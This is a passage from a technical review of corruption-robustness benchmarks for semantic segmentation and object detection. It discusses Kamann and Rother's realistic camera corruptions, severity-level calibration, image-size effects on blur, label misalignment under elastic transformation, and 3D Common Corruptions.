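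The noise depends on brightness because of the logarithm. A black pixel (Φ = 0) becomes 1 inside the brackets and a white one (Φ = 1) becomes 2. If the random term is 0.1, the black pixel moves from 0 to log₂(1.1), or 0.14, and the white one from 1 to log₂(2.1), or 1.07. Small disturbances therefore shift the darkest pixels about twice as much as the brightest. Real noise has several sources, such as the random arrival of photons and stray current in the sensor. The formula approximates their combined pattern rather than simulating each source.

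Kamann and Rother modelled blur on a real lens. No lens focuses a point of light to a perfect point, and the shape of the resulting smear is called the point-spread function. Gaussian blur applies the same smear to the whole image, whereas a real lens smears more towards the edges, and in different shapes. Kamann and Rother used the lens-design program Zemax to compute these shapes for a typical front-facing car camera with a 90-degree field of view. Their lens blur has three severity levels instead of five, and they applied it only to Cityscapes.

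The third addition is barrel distortion, which makes straight lines bow outwards as in a wide-angle photograph. Software can straighten such images, but a lens's distortion changes over time and with its surroundings, and straightening loses some detail. A system may therefore do better with the distorted image. Kamann and Rother applied the same distortion to the labels as to the pixels.

The distortion results changed between two versions of the study. In the first, GSCNN scored 42.7 on distorted Cityscapes images, and the DeepLabv3+ networks were far ahead of all the others. In an extended version, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Respect to Common Corruptions*, Kamann and Rother (2020) report a score of 76.4 for GSCNN, the best of all twelve networks, and conclude that the networks handle distortion about equally well. GSCNN's other scores are the same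 in both versions, so the difference presumably comes from how they ran the distortion test.

### Were the realistic effects easier or just weaker?

Below are the average mIoU scores on Cityscapes for GSCNN, the best network on clean images, and for DeepLabv3+ with Xception-71, its strongest backbone.

| Cityscapes images | GSCNN | Xception-71 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.9 | 78.6 |
| Gaussian blur | 60.1 | 60.4 |
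| Defocus blur | 58.4 | 60.9 |
| Lens blur | 80.3 | 76.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| Speckle noise | 24.7 | 41.2 |
| Intensity-dependent noise | 29.7 | 50.2 |

GSCNN loses 20.8 points to Gaussian blur but only 0.6 to lens blur, and Xception-71 scores more than three times as high under the camera-like noise as under Gaussian noise. These gaps could suggest that ImageNet-C exaggerates the danger and that networks cope well with the blur and noise real cameras produce. Kamann and Rother draw this conclusion for blur, writing that many networks perform well under real-world corruptions such as lens blur.

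But the realistic effects were also much weaker. The supplement to the first version lists signal-to-noise ratios, which measure the strength of the image relative to the noise, in decibels. A drop of 3 decibels means twice the noise power.

| Severity level | Gaussian noise | Speckle noise | Intensity-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 | 17.0 | 20.5 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 14.5 | 18.6 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 14.4 |

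Even at level 3, the intensity-dependent noise is weaker than Gaussian noise at level 1. The average gap is almost 8 decibels, so the Gaussian noise has about six times the power. We therefore can't infer whether realistic noise is easier from Xception-71's scores of 14.9 with Gaussian noise and 50.2 with intensity-dependent noise.

Speckle noise is a closer comparison because it is only about 4 decibels stronger on average than the intensity-dependent noise. Yet four of the twelve networks (ResNet-50, ResNet-38, PSPNet and FCN8s) score lower under the weaker, intensity-dependent noise. FCN8s, for example, scores 18.8 under intensity-dependent noise and 24.9 under speckle noise. In their extended version, Kamann and Rother plotted ResNet-50's scores against the signal-to-noise ratio and found that it did significantly worse under intensity-dependent noise than under speckle noise. For this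 network at least, the more realistic noise is harder at comparable strengths, the opposite of what the Gaussian comparison suggests.

Comparing corruptions at equal signal-to-noise ratios isn't fully conclusive, because Michaelis and colleagues found that the amount of pixel change poorly predicts how much performance drops. A better test would set corruption strengths from measurements, such as the noise a particular car camera produces at dusk.

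Lens blur was also much weaker than the other blurs by this measure, and its average covers three levels while theirs cover five. But part of its advantage remains when levels with similar signal-to-noise ratios are compared. Every DeepLabv3+ backbone scores considerably higher at the first two levels of lens blur than under the mildest defocus and motion blur. At the third level, the score drops quickly to about that of the other blurs.

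Kamann and Rother suggest that the networks have learned to cope with slight lens blur because the training photographs were themselves taken through lenses. Another explanation is that lens blur may be weakest where it would do the most harm. They observed that blur mainly makes the networks misclassify small, distant objects, so that they overlook people or confuse them with riders. In a view down a road, distant objects tend to appear near the middle of the image, where lens blur is weakest. Blurring the whole image with the smear from the edge of the lens would help to decide between these explanations. If the networks have learned to handle lens blur, they should still do well.

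The damage from noise also varies greatly with the dataset. On Pascal VOC, Xception-71 scores 76.7 on clean images and 56.6 under Gaussian noise, so it keeps 74% of its clean score. On Cityscapes it keeps 19%. Both datasets use the same noise program and severity levels, but the signal-to-noise ratio is more than 5 decibels higher on Pascal images at each of the three levels. Level 3 on Pascal is about as noisy as level 1 on Cityscapes. This is probably because Cityscapes images are darker, so the same random values are larger relative to the signal.

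### Which parts of a network make it robust

In object detection, stronger backbones had raised the clean score on COCO while the loss under corruption stayed at about 18 points. In segmentation the loss itself shrinks. Averaging over all of Kamann and Rother's corruptions on Cityscapes except lens blur gives these results:

| Network | Clean mIoU | Average under corruption | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
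| DeepLabv3+, MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 33.4 | 38.6 |
| DeepLabv3+, ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| DeepLabv3+, ResNet-101 | 77.1 | 41.1 | 36.0 |
| DeepLabv3+, Xception-41 | 77.8 | 44.3 | 33.5 |
| DeepLabv3+, Xception-71 | 78.6 | 45.1 | 33.5 |
| GSCNN (2020 distortion score) | 80.9 | 41.4 | 39.5 |

From MobileNet-V2 to Xception-71, the clean score rises by 6.6 points and the average score under corruption by 11.7, so the better backbones lose less to corruption, both in points and as a percentage of their clean score. Kamann and Rother contrasted this with image classification, where Hendrycks and Dietterich had found hardly any progress in relative robustness. But the pattern doesn't extend to networks of different designs. GSCNN has the best clean score but loses more points under corruption than MobileNet-V2.

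To find out which components matter, Kamann and Rother removed or replaced one part of DeepLabv3+ at a time and retrained the network on clean images. Across all backbones and datasets, this took 102 training runs.

#### The Dense Prediction Cell

The clearest warning concerns the module DeepLabv3+ uses to compare features at several scales. This is normally atrous spatial pyramid pooling (ASPP), which runs three filters in parallel. Each filter samples spaced-apart points to cover a wide area, and each uses a different spacing. The Dense Prediction Cell is an alternative found by a computer search for the design with the highest score on clean images.

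With Xception-71 on Cityscapes, the Dense Prediction Cell raises the clean score from 78.6 to 78.8, the best of any DeepLabv3+ variant. But it lowers the score from 14.9 to 7.3 under Gaussian noise, from 10.8 to 2.8 under impulse noise, and from 40.2 to 32.0 under JPEG compression. The average under corruption drops from 45.1 to 41.7, so a developer who chose between the two modules by clean score alone would pick the one that does worse on corrupted images.

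Kamann and Rother think the search fitted the design too closely to clean data. They also suggest that the Dense Prediction Cell may learn less about how objects look at different scales because it first passes everything through a single filter with a small spacing.

The size of the loss depends on the corruptions tested and on the backbone. About two thirds of it comes from the five kinds of noise, and the Dense Prediction Cell scores slightly higher under frosted-glass blur, contrast, frost, lens blur and distortion. With ResNet-50, the Dense Prediction Cell improves the score under all five noises, for example from 6.5 to 10.7 under Gaussian noise. The computer search had used Xception-71, which may be why the loss is so large with that backbone. On ADE20K, where all the networks score much lower, the choice of module makes little difference.

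#### Spacing, shortcuts and pooling

The backbone also uses atrous (or dilated) convolutions, which are filters with spaced sampling points. Replacing them with ordinary filters lowers Xception-71's score by only 0.7 points on clean Cityscapes images, but by 3.0 under defocus blur and 7.2 under Gaussian noise. Kamann and Rother's explanation for blur is that neighbouring pixels in a blurred image are nearly alike, so a filter that skips some of them gathers more information. The filters don't help against blur on Pascal VOC, where few images contain the small, distant objects that a network without them tends to miss.

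The effects of other parts are even less consistent:

- Removing ASPP altogether lowers Xception-71's clean score to 73.9 but raises its score under Gaussian noise to 18.5.
- A shortcut that passes early features directly to the decoder helps ResNet-101 against intensity-dependent noise, where removing it lowers the score from 39.9 to 30.3. Without the same shortcut, Xception-41 does better, at 51.7 instead of 48.6.
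- Global average pooling, which summarises the whole image in one set of values, improves nearly everything on Pascal VOC. On Cityscapes, it lowers Xception-71's score under Gaussian noise from 14.9 to 9.7.

Kamann and Rother advise matching a model's design to the corruptions its application will meet, with particular care over the Dense Prediction Cell in low light, where images are noisy. Their camera-like noise also lowered that module's score with Xception-71 from 50.2 to 42.4, so the advice doesn't rest only on the standard noise types.

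They are less certain why some corruptions do so much more damage than others. Noise, snow, frost and JPEG compression hurt most, and they disturb texture more than blur, brightness and distortion do. Geirhos and colleagues had found that image classifiers rely more on texture than on shape, and that a stronger reliance on shape makes them more robust. GSCNN fits this only in part. Its shape branch may help to explain its good scores in fog and under brightness changes, but it does worse than every other network in the study under Gaussian and impulse noise, and its score falls to 12.0 under JPEG compression. Noise may well damage the outlines that a shape branch depends on.

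### From 76 models to SAM 3

SemSegBench, the segmentation half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, tests 76 trained models on four datasets, using the fifteen standard ImageNet-C corruptions. It lists lens aberrations as a future addition, so the largest comparison of segmentation networks does not cover the camera effects that Kamann and Rother thought were missing.

SemSegBench uses DetecBench's worst-case score, GAM, with mIoU in place of AP. It leaves out the depth-based corruptions that had sharply lowered the detectors' scores, so its GAM separates the models better. Kamann and Rother's Cityscapes results, though averaged over several levels, suggest how much a single corruption can still matter. Of their twelve networks, GSCNN ranks fourth by average under corruption but last by worst result, 2.6 under impulse noise.

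On ADE20K, models with better clean scores tend to have a better GAM, though every model's score drops considerably under corruption. InternImage does best under corruption and has a good clean score, while DeepLabV3, the predecessor of DeepLabv3+, performs poorly under corruption. The number of parameters is only weakly related to robustness. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports that results on synthetic corruptions correlate strongly with results on real driving images taken in bad conditions.

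As in detection, transformer backbones are significantly more robust than convolutional ones. However, the paper counts InternImage, the most robust model in the comparison, as a transformer. InternImage's core operation is a deformable convolution, the kind of filter that had already made Faster R-CNN more robust on COCO, so its result is evidence that robustness doesn't require attention. Transformer-based models such as SegFormer still support the general trend.

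More recent models don't have a fixed list of classes. SAM 3, the third version of Meta's Segment Anything Model, marks whatever a text prompt names. *ROSE-SAM3* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods based on SAM 3 on RS-OVSS-C, a corrupted version of eight aerial and satellite datasets. The paper's own method keeps SAM 3 unchanged and selects extra descriptions for each class, such as one of rooftops to help find buildings.

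RS-OVSS-C applies six corruptions at a single strength: Gaussian noise, motion blur, reduced resolution, fog, shadow and stripes. Like COD10K-C's fog, its fog blends every pixel with the same light grey. That is less of a problem in a satellite image taken from straight above than in a street scene, because the ground is all about equally far from the camera. The shadow is a dark ellipse in a fixed position, which doesn't look much like the shadow of a cloud or a building.

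The losses are small. ROSE-SAM3 averages 57.3 mIoU on clean images and 54.7 under corruption, with a low of 52.4 under Gaussian noise. SegEarth-OV3, another method based on SAM 3, drops from 53.8 to 51.8. But a third, ActiveSAM, improves from 47.9 to 50.0. Noise and fog are unlikely to help a model across eight datasets, so the clean and corrupted tests may have differed in some other way. If they did, that difference could affect scores by as much as the losses reported for the other two methods.

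The ranking under corruption is more reliable, since it doesn't depend on the clean scores. Song and colleagues' method has the highest average under all six corruptions, although it chose its descriptions using clean images. It is still unclear whether SAM 3 itself is more robust than older networks such as DeepLabv3+, because Song's group tested it on different images and at only one strength per corruption.

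## Severity levels, image size and labels that no longer fit

Researchers who applied ImageNet-C's corruptions to detection and segmentation usually kept its five severity levels, many of its settings and each image's original labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich made these choices for small photographs with one label each. Street-scene images are much larger, so the same settings can affect them differently. Their labels also include positions, which can be wrong after the image is corrupted.

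### What a severity level amounts to

A severity level is a position in a corruption's list of settings, so two corruptions at the same level need not be equally strong. The machine-learning library YAMLE contains an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code. In that copy, level 3 of Gaussian noise adds random values with a standard deviation of 0.18, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Level 3 of JPEG compression saves the image at a quality of 15 out of 100.

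Becker and colleagues checked how strong each level is on COCO images. They compared every corrupted image with its original using three standard measures:

- PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses the average squared pixel error in decibels. Higher means closer to the original, and a drop of 6 decibels means that the typical error has doubled.
- SSIM, structural similarity, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two images. Identical images score 1.
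- LPIPS compares the features that a neural network computes from the two images. Identical images score 0, and higher means more different.

| Corruption | PSNR at levels 1, 3, 5 (dB) | LPIPS at levels 1, 3, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 28.1, 26.7, 24.4 | 0.215, 0.286, 0.416 |
| Defocus blur | 24.6, 22.2, 20.7 | 0.276, 0.428, 0.534 |
| Gaussian noise | 22.3, 15.8, 10.6 | 0.329, 0.513, 0.664 |
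| Impulse noise | 20.0, 15.2, 10.4 | 0.309, 0.491, 0.662 |
| Fog | 13.9, 12.3, 11.8 | 0.206, 0.311, 0.404 |
| Frost | 12.4, 9.7, 9.8 | 0.248, 0.394, 0.434 |
| Elastic transformation | 14.4, 18.7, 18.2 | 0.424, 0.207, 0.404 |

At level 3, the PSNR values correspond to a typical pixel error of about 12 out of 255 brightness steps for JPEG compression, 41 for Gaussian noise and 83 for frost. A chart showing that a detector loses more performance under frost than under JPEG compression at level 3 therefore compares a large pixel change with a small one.

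The measures also rank corruptions differently by strength. The harshest JPEG compression is milder than the weakest Gaussian noise by PSNR (24.4 against 22.3 decibels) but stronger by LPIPS (0.416 against 0.329).

A higher level also doesn't always mean a stronger effect. Elastic transformation has LPIPS values of 0.424, 0.511, 0.207, 0.332 and 0.404 at levels 1 to 5, so its first two levels change the image most. The settings in YAMLE may explain this. The program first moves three points near the middle of the image at random, and the rest of the image shifts with them. The points can move by up to 10% of the image's side at level 1 and 20% at level 2, but only 2% from level 3 upwards. The later levels mainly add stronger local ripples.

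Colour saturation, one of the four tuning corruptions, is similarly irregular. Its first two levels remove colour and the other three exaggerate it. Level 3 only doubles the saturation and is the weakest of the five by LPIPS.

Severity levels also differ between software packages. Becker's group compared ImageNet-C's Gaussian blur with one from ARNIQA, a model for judging image quality. ARNIQA's blur leaves the image unchanged at level 1. Its level 3 is close to level 1 of ImageNet-C's blur, at 27.4 and 27.5 decibels, with LPIPS values of 0.161 and 0.171.

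The SSIM figures are harder to use. At level 5 the two blurs have similar PSNR and LPIPS values, but the SSIM distance from perfect similarity is 0.032 for ImageNet-C's blur and 0.393 for ARNIQA's. Becker's group probably computed the two sets of SSIM values differently.

#### COCO-Degradation

COCO-Degradation applies 59 effects at five levels to all 5,000 COCO validation images. Nineteen effects come from ImageNet-C, 24 come from image-quality research, and 16 simulate camera and system faults. Becker and colleagues report that ImageNet-C's effects generally lower the performance of the detector YOLOv10-m more than the image-quality effects do at the same level. They attribute this to ImageNet-C's effects being designed as stress tests, whereas the image-quality effects are meant to cover a range of visible quality.

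Judging by the measurements, software faults probably explain part of the difference. Five of the 24 image-quality effects, including quantization and colour blocks, leave the images unchanged at every level, so a detector that does well on them has not been tested on corrupted images. JPEG compression from the same collection is too strong, with a PSNR of just 4.9 decibels at level 1. A tester who looked only at the level numbers could have missed these problems.

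### Why fog can do less harm than impulse noise

Equalizing the levels by pixel change wouldn't make them equally difficult. As Michaelis and colleagues found on Pascal-C, neither pixel change nor SSIM is a good guide to how much a detector loses. The settings for fog and impulse noise show why. For large images, YAMLE's level 3 fog replaces a brightness value *x* with

$$x' = \frac{x + 2.5\,t}{3.5}$$

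where *t* is the value of the cloud texture at that pixel and the brightest original value is 1. The formula changes nearly every pixel. But the cloud texture varies little between neighbouring pixels, so the difference between two neighbours mostly just shrinks to 1/3.5, or 29%, of what it was. The outline of a car becomes fainter but stays in the same place.

Impulse noise at level 3 replaces 9% of the colour values with the minimum or maximum. Even this share can disrupt a convolutional network, because each filter combines many values at once. The first filters in ResNet-50 cover 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, or 147 values, of which about 13 will be false. The chance that a patch of this size contains no false values is about one in a million. The false values also create sharp local contrasts, which many early filters respond to.

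Kamann and Rother's results on Cityscapes fit this explanation. DeepLabv3+ with Xception-71 scores 78.6 on clean images, 64.1 in fog and 10.8 under impulse noise, even though the noise average omits the two strongest severity levels. However, fog lowers PSPNet's score much more, from 78.8 to 34.4.

At level 3, LPIPS is higher for impulse noise (0.491) than for fog (0.311), which matches the order of the damage they do, while fog is the larger change by PSNR. The match is plausible because LPIPS is based on a network's features and so partly measures what disturbs neural networks. But one pair of corruptions doesn't show that LPIPS predicts detection scores in general, and Becker and colleagues present all three measures as descriptions of strength rather than predictions of difficulty.

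The imdeg software library can match effects by measured strength. The user requests a standard strength, and the library picks the closest original level. With only five levels, the match can be rough. The result also depends on whether strength is measured by PSNR or SSIM. 3D Common Corruptions uses SSIM to match its levels to ImageNet-C's. Matching by PSNR would make fog weaker or impulse noise stronger, which would widen the gap in difficulty between them.

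### The same blur on a larger image

ImageNet-C's settings suit small images. The functions in the PyPI package *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions* are meant for images of 224 by 224 pixels, while Cityscapes frames measure 2,048 by 1,024.

In YAMLE's version, some corruptions grow with the image and others have a fixed size in pixels:

| How the effect depends on image size | Corruptions |
|---|---|
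| Grows with the image | Zoom blur, the largest clouds in fog, the overall shift in elastic transformation |
| Has a fixed extent in pixels | Defocus, Gaussian, motion and frosted-glass blur, snow streaks, pixelation |
| Changes each value without regard to size | Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise, brightness, contrast, saturation |

At level 5, pixelation shrinks the image to 25% of its width and height and enlarges it again, which produces blocks of about 4 by 4 pixels however large the image is. Because the setting is a percentage, it is easy to assume wrongly that the blocks grow with the image.

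Defocus blur spreads each pixel over a disc, whose radius is one of the settings. For small images YAMLE has separate, weaker settings, but everything from 65 pixels upwards shares one list. At level 3 the radii are as follows:

| Image width | Blur radius | Radius as a share of the width |
|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 0.5 pixels | 1.6% |
| 64 pixels | 1.5 pixels | 2.3% |
| 224 pixels | 6 pixels | 2.7% |
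| 2,048 pixels | 6 pixels | 0.3% |

A blur disc with a radius of 6 pixels is 13 pixels across. A pedestrian who takes up 5% of the width of a 224-pixel-wide photograph is 11 pixels wide, narrower than the disc, and blends into the background. In a Cityscapes frame, which is 2,048 pixels wide, the same pedestrian is 102 pixels wide, and the blur only softens the outline. Blurring the Cityscapes frame in proportion would take a radius of 6 × 2,048 / 224, or about 55 pixels.

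Michaelis's group used imagecorruptions, their own adaptation of the code, for Cityscapes-C, so its settings may differ from YAMLE's. Any fixed radius would have the same problem.

On large street scenes, a fixed blur radius makes the benchmark mainly a test of distant objects, not simply an easier test. Some distant people are only 10 pixels wide, and the blur hides them as thoroughly as it hides a small object in a photograph. This matches Kamann and Rother's observation that blur on Cityscapes mostly leads to errors on things far from the camera. It may also contribute to the especially low relative scores on Cityscapes-C, which Michaelis and colleagues attribute to the dataset's many small objects.

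Two groups could use the same images, corruption code and detector and still get different scores if one corrupts the images before resizing them and the other does so afterwards. The detectors in Becker's study work on images scaled to 640 pixels. If a tester blurs a 2,048-pixel frame and then shrinks it to 640, the blur radius of 6 shrinks to less than 2. Noise also weakens, to roughly a third, because each new pixel can average about ten old ones. If the tester resizes first, both corruptions reach the detector at full strength.

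Adapting the code can also introduce errors. YAMLE's frost function lists settings for images above 64 pixels but raises an error when it receives one. Its fog function accepts only sizes that are powers of two, which rules out ImageNet-C's 224-pixel images.

### Boxes that stay behind

Elastic transformation moves objects, but Becker and colleagues warn that the boxes in COCO-Degradation don't move with them. Part of the measured drop in score therefore comes from misplaced labels, and a detector that located every object perfectly in the distorted image would still lose points.

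With YAMLE's settings, the middle of a 640 by 640 pixel image typically moves about 26 pixels both horizontally and vertically at level 1, 52 at level 2 and 5 from level 3 upwards. For a box of 100 by 100 pixels, the IoU between the old label and the object's new position would then be about 0.38, 0.13 and 0.82. A detection that matched the new position exactly would fail every COCO threshold at levels 1 and 2, and would pass seven of the ten (0.50 to 0.80) from level 3. Small objects are affected more, as the same 5-pixel shift gives a box of 20 by 20 pixels an IoU of only 0.39.

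The shift also leaves gaps at the edges of the image, which the program fills by mirroring the adjacent area. A car near the edge can then appear twice but have only one label, so if a detector reports both copies, one counts as a false detection.

Elastic transformation is one of fifteen corruptions, which limits its effect on the average. If correct labels raised a detector's score under it by 20 points, mPC would rise by 20 / 15, or 1.3 points. That is still sizeable compared with the 1.9-point gap between Cascade R-CNN and Faster R-CNN under corruption on COCO. Since all detectors are scored against the same wrong labels, some of the error cancels in comparisons between them. The error doesn't cancel in rPC, which compares a score on wrong labels with one on correct labels.

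Zoom blur causes a milder mismatch between objects and their labels. It averages the picture with enlarged copies of itself, up to 30% larger at level 5. An object 200 pixels from the centre becomes a smear that extends to 260 pixels from the centre, and the middle of the smear lies about 27 pixels further out than the original object. A real camera moving forwards also records an object at several positions during one exposure, and the original label matches only the first.

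Kamann and Rother avoided this mismatch in their lens distortion by distorting the labels together with the image. Image programs usually average neighbouring values when they distort a picture, but segmentation labels are class numbers. In the usual Cityscapes numbering, a person is 11, a rider 12 and a car 13, so averaging the labels along the border between a person and a car would produce the label for a rider. They therefore gave each new pixel the label of the nearest original pixel.

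The same can be done for boxes. Albumentations' *ElasticTransform*, a tool for varying training images, applies the same elastic distortion to an image, its masks and its boxes. COCO and Cityscapes both have object outlines, so a tester could draw a new box around each distorted mask. Corrupted versions of these datasets could therefore keep elastic transformation and still have correct labels.

### Labels for objects nobody can see

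A correctly placed label can also be unfair if the corruption has hidden the object. For example, a distant pedestrian 5 pixels wide and 12 high covers 60 pixels. Defocus blur at level 5 spreads each pixel over a disc of about 314 pixels, so at most 60 / 314, or 19%, of the pedestrian's contrast with a plain background remains. If the pedestrian was 40 brightness steps darker than the road, the difference is now at most 8. Noise of the strength used in ImageNet-C would hide that difference completely, and the benchmark would still count the pedestrian as missed.

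Objects hidden by a corruption limit the score a detector can reach. If a corruption makes one object in five impossible to find, recall can't exceed 80% except by lucky guesses, and even an ideal detector would have an AP of about 80. Without knowing this limit, a tester can't tell whether a 20-point drop comes from a weakness in the detector or from missing information in the image. The limit also varies with the dataset, because small objects disappear first.

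Michaelis and colleagues introduce their benchmark with a snowy picture in which people can still easily see the objects that the detector misses. They also cite Geirhos and colleagues, who found that classification networks get worse much faster than people as corruption gets stronger. This is good evidence that networks have room to improve, but it comes from whole pictures with a single label, so it doesn't show how many distant pedestrians remain visible in a corrupted street scene.

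A test of a car's safety should count hidden objects, because a pedestrian is on the road whether or not the camera can see them, and a system that misses many people in fog needs to slow down or use another sensor. In a comparison of detectors, though, hidden objects mostly add misses that no design could avoid. Counting them can also reward guessing, since a segmentation network that labels an unreadable patch beside a road as "car" will often be right just because cars are often there.

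One remedy is to show people a sample of the corrupted images and ask them to mark the objects they can still see. Testers could then report one score for all objects and another for the visible ones. Pascal VOC's scoring already does something similar by ignoring objects that annotators marked as difficult.

### Every corruption or one per image

Michaelis and colleagues applied every corruption at every severity level to every image. Oksuz and colleagues (2023) made a version of COCO-C with only one corruption per image. According to Becker and colleagues, they assigned the corruptions by going through the list in turn. Testing on this version takes about as much compute as testing on the clean images.

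Testing each image with only one corruption at one level takes less compute than the full design but gives much less detail. Nineteen corruptions at five levels make 95 combinations, which leaves about 53 of COCO's 5,000 validation images for each. At COCO's average of seven or eight objects per image, that is about 400 objects across 80 classes, or five per class. This is far too few to measure AP separately for, say, motion blur at level 4. The images also differ between corruptions, so one corruption may look harder only because it was applied to more crowded scenes. The full design avoids this by applying every corruption to the same images.

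The two designs can give different scores even with unlimited images, because AP depends on how detections are ranked. Suppose a detector finds both cars in a set of foggy images with confidence 0.6 and no false detections. In a set of noisy images, it reports two false cars with confidence 0.9 and the two real ones with confidence 0.5. AP is 1 in the fog and 0.5 in the noise, for an average of 0.75. If the detections from both sets are ranked in a single list, the two false cars come before all four real ones, so precision never rises above 4/6 and AP is 0.67.

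The lower score is useful because it can reflect a detector becoming overconfident under noise. This matters because a car's software often uses one confidence threshold for all conditions. Averaging separate AP scores hides the overconfidence, since each condition's detections are ranked separately. But a tester needs the separate scores to find out which corruption caused the errors.

Neither design combines corruptions on the same image, although a photograph taken from a moving car at night may well be noisy, blurred and compressed. Becker's library can apply several effects in sequence. The tester has to report their order, because blurring smooths only the noise that is already in the image.

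### When the ranking can still be trusted

A defender of these benchmarks can accept all of this and still argue that they are useful for comparing detectors. If every detector faces the same images, corruptions and labels, the better one should still score higher, even if the scale is arbitrary.

If one model scores at least as high as another in every condition, its average is also at least as high, however the conditions are weighted. In Kamann and Rother's Cityscapes results, DeepLabv3+ scores higher with Xception-71 than with MobileNet-V2 under each of the nineteen corruptions, averaged over the severity levels. Counting frost double or leaving out JPEG compression therefore can't change their order.

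The defence is weaker when each model wins under some corruptions. GSCNN beats Xception-71 in fog and under brightness changes, averaging 71.9 against 66.1. Under the four noises from ImageNet-C, Xception-71 averages 21.6 and GSCNN 9.9. If the final score consisted of only these two groups, GSCNN would win as long as noise made up less than about a third of it, so ImageNet-C's equal weighting of corruptions would decide the winner.

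The severity settings can also change which model ranks first. GSCNN is the better of the two on clean images, so it must also be better when the noise is weak enough. The order reverses somewhere between no noise and ImageNet-C's noise. A benchmark with milder noise could therefore rank GSCNN first with the same corruptions and weights.

Random variation is a smaller concern, at least for noise corruptions. Kamann and Rother report a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points for the noise scores of Xception-71 and its variants, far less than the gaps between these two networks. Severity levels at which every model fails are a bigger problem because they lower all the averages without helping to distinguish the models.

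The five-level severity scale can also stop too early. Becker and colleagues observe that some detectors stay fairly stable up to level 5 and fail abruptly under stronger corruption. Two detectors with equal scores at all five levels may therefore differ greatly in how much further corruption they can tolerate.

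## How 3D Common Corruptions uses scene depth and geometry

ImageNet-C's corruptions don't depend on an object's distance from the camera. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) set out to correct this in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*. Most of their corruptions use the scene's geometry, so near and far objects change by different amounts. The group argue that this makes the corruptions more likely to occur in the real world.

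### Twenty corruptions and the data they need

The set has twenty corruptions in eight groups. Eight corruptions need a depth map as well as the image. Nine need a 3D mesh, which models the scene's surfaces as small connected polygons, and three need only the image.

| Group | Corruptions | Needed besides the image |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of field | Near focus, far focus | Depth map |
| Camera motion | XY-motion blur (sideways or up and down), Z-motion blur (forwards or backwards) | Depth map |
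| Video | Average bit rate, constant rate factor, bit error | Depth map |
| Weather | Fog 3D | Depth map |
| Lighting | Flash, shadow, multi-illumination | Mesh |
| View changes | Field of view, camera roll, camera pitch, view jitter | Mesh or panoramic image |
| Semantics | Occlusion, scale | Mesh with labelled objects |
| Noise | Low-light noise, ISO noise, colour quantization | Nothing |

A neural network can estimate a depth map from a single photograph, so researchers can apply eleven of the twenty corruptions to almost any dataset. Few datasets include a mesh, which usually requires someone to scan the scene.

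3D Common Corruptions also includes noise corruptions that do not use scene geometry. It includes them because they are common in real cameras and missing from ImageNet-C. Low-light noise darkens the image, then adds noise from the random arrival of photons and from the camera's electronics. ISO noise keeps the photon noise fixed and varies the electronic noise. Colour quantization reduces the number of brightness steps in each colour.

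### Focus and camera movement

ImageNet-C's defocus blur spreads every pixel over a disc of the same size, whereas a real lens keeps objects at one distance sharp and blurs the rest. To imitate a lens, the near-focus and far-focus programs split the scene into layers by depth and keep the nearest or farthest part sharp. They blur each layer separately, by an amount based on its distance from the sharp part, then blend the layers into one picture.

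In a real lens focused at a distance $d_f$, the size of the blur disc for an object at distance $d$ is proportional to

$$\left|\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{d_f}\right|$$

With the focus at 2 metres, this is 0.5 for an object at 1 metre, 0.25 for one at 4 metres and 0.45 for one at 20 metres, so an object 1 metre in front of the focus is blurrier than one 18 metres behind it. The layered method takes 0.87 seconds for a batch of 128 small images, compared with 0.54 seconds for ordinary defocus blur, which is fast enough to use during training.

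To simulate motion blur, the program turns the photograph into a cloud of coloured 3D points by placing each pixel at the distance given in the depth map. It then moves a virtual camera along a short path, renders the view from several positions and combines the views into one blurred image. If the camera's focal length is *f* pixels and it moves sideways by *T* metres, a point at distance *Z* shifts by *fT/Z* pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a movement of 2 centimetres, an object 2 metres away smears over 10 pixels, and an object 20 metres away smears over 1 pixel.

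ImageNet-C's motion blur affects near and far objects equally. This is wrong for a camera that moves sideways but about right for one that rotates, because rotation shifts near and far points alike. Much of the shake of a hand-held camera is rotation, so uniform blur is more realistic than Kar and colleagues suggest.

Distance matters more when the camera moves forwards. If the camera advances half a metre, a point 200 pixels from the image centre shifts 22 pixels at a distance of 5 metres and 2 pixels at 50 metres. ImageNet-C's zoom blur enlarges near and distant parts of the scene by the same factor, as if the camera were approaching a flat poster.

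The rendered blur also has a weakness, because a single photograph doesn't show what is behind the objects in front. When the virtual camera moves, gaps open beside those objects, and a neural network fills them with invented background. More of the picture is invented when the camera follows a longer path.

The video corruptions also start with a camera path. The program renders a short clip from one photograph, compresses it in the H.265 video format or adds transmission errors, and keeps one frame.

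### Light, viewpoint and occlusion

Kar's group create the lighting corruptions by placing lamps in the mesh with Blender, a 3D graphics program. The flash corruption puts a lamp at the camera, so a wall 1 metre away receives sixteen times as much light as one 4 metres away. Shadow puts the lamp outside the picture, so objects cast shadows across the scene, and multi-illumination uses several lamps of different strengths.

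If the program tilts the camera, the original labels no longer fit the image, but the program can also use the mesh to calculate correct labels for the new view. Kar and colleagues test mainly two tasks for which this is easy: predicting depth and surface normals (the direction each visible surface faces).

To create occlusion, the program selects an object, such as a fridge, and finds camera positions from which something else hides part of it. Earlier tests blanked out random patches of the image instead. The occlusion ratio is the number of hidden pixels divided by the number the object would cover if nothing were in front of it.

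Kar's group tested this on Replica, a set of detailed indoor scans, using two models that label every pixel and separate individual objects. One was trained on Taskonomy, a large collection of indoor images with 3D data, and the other on the more varied Omnidata. The Omnidata model was generally more robust, but the effect depended on the object. Predictions for fridges held steady until half the fridge was hidden, while the Omnidata model's predictions for couches got worse more evenly as more of the couch was hidden.

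These curves are more informative to a developer than an average over five severity levels, which would hide the threshold for fridges. But they don't isolate the effect of occlusion, because a camera that moves behind a plant also records the fridge from a different angle and distance. Rendering the same views with the plant removed from the mesh would separate the effect of occlusion from that of the change in viewpoint.

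### Fog that thickens with distance

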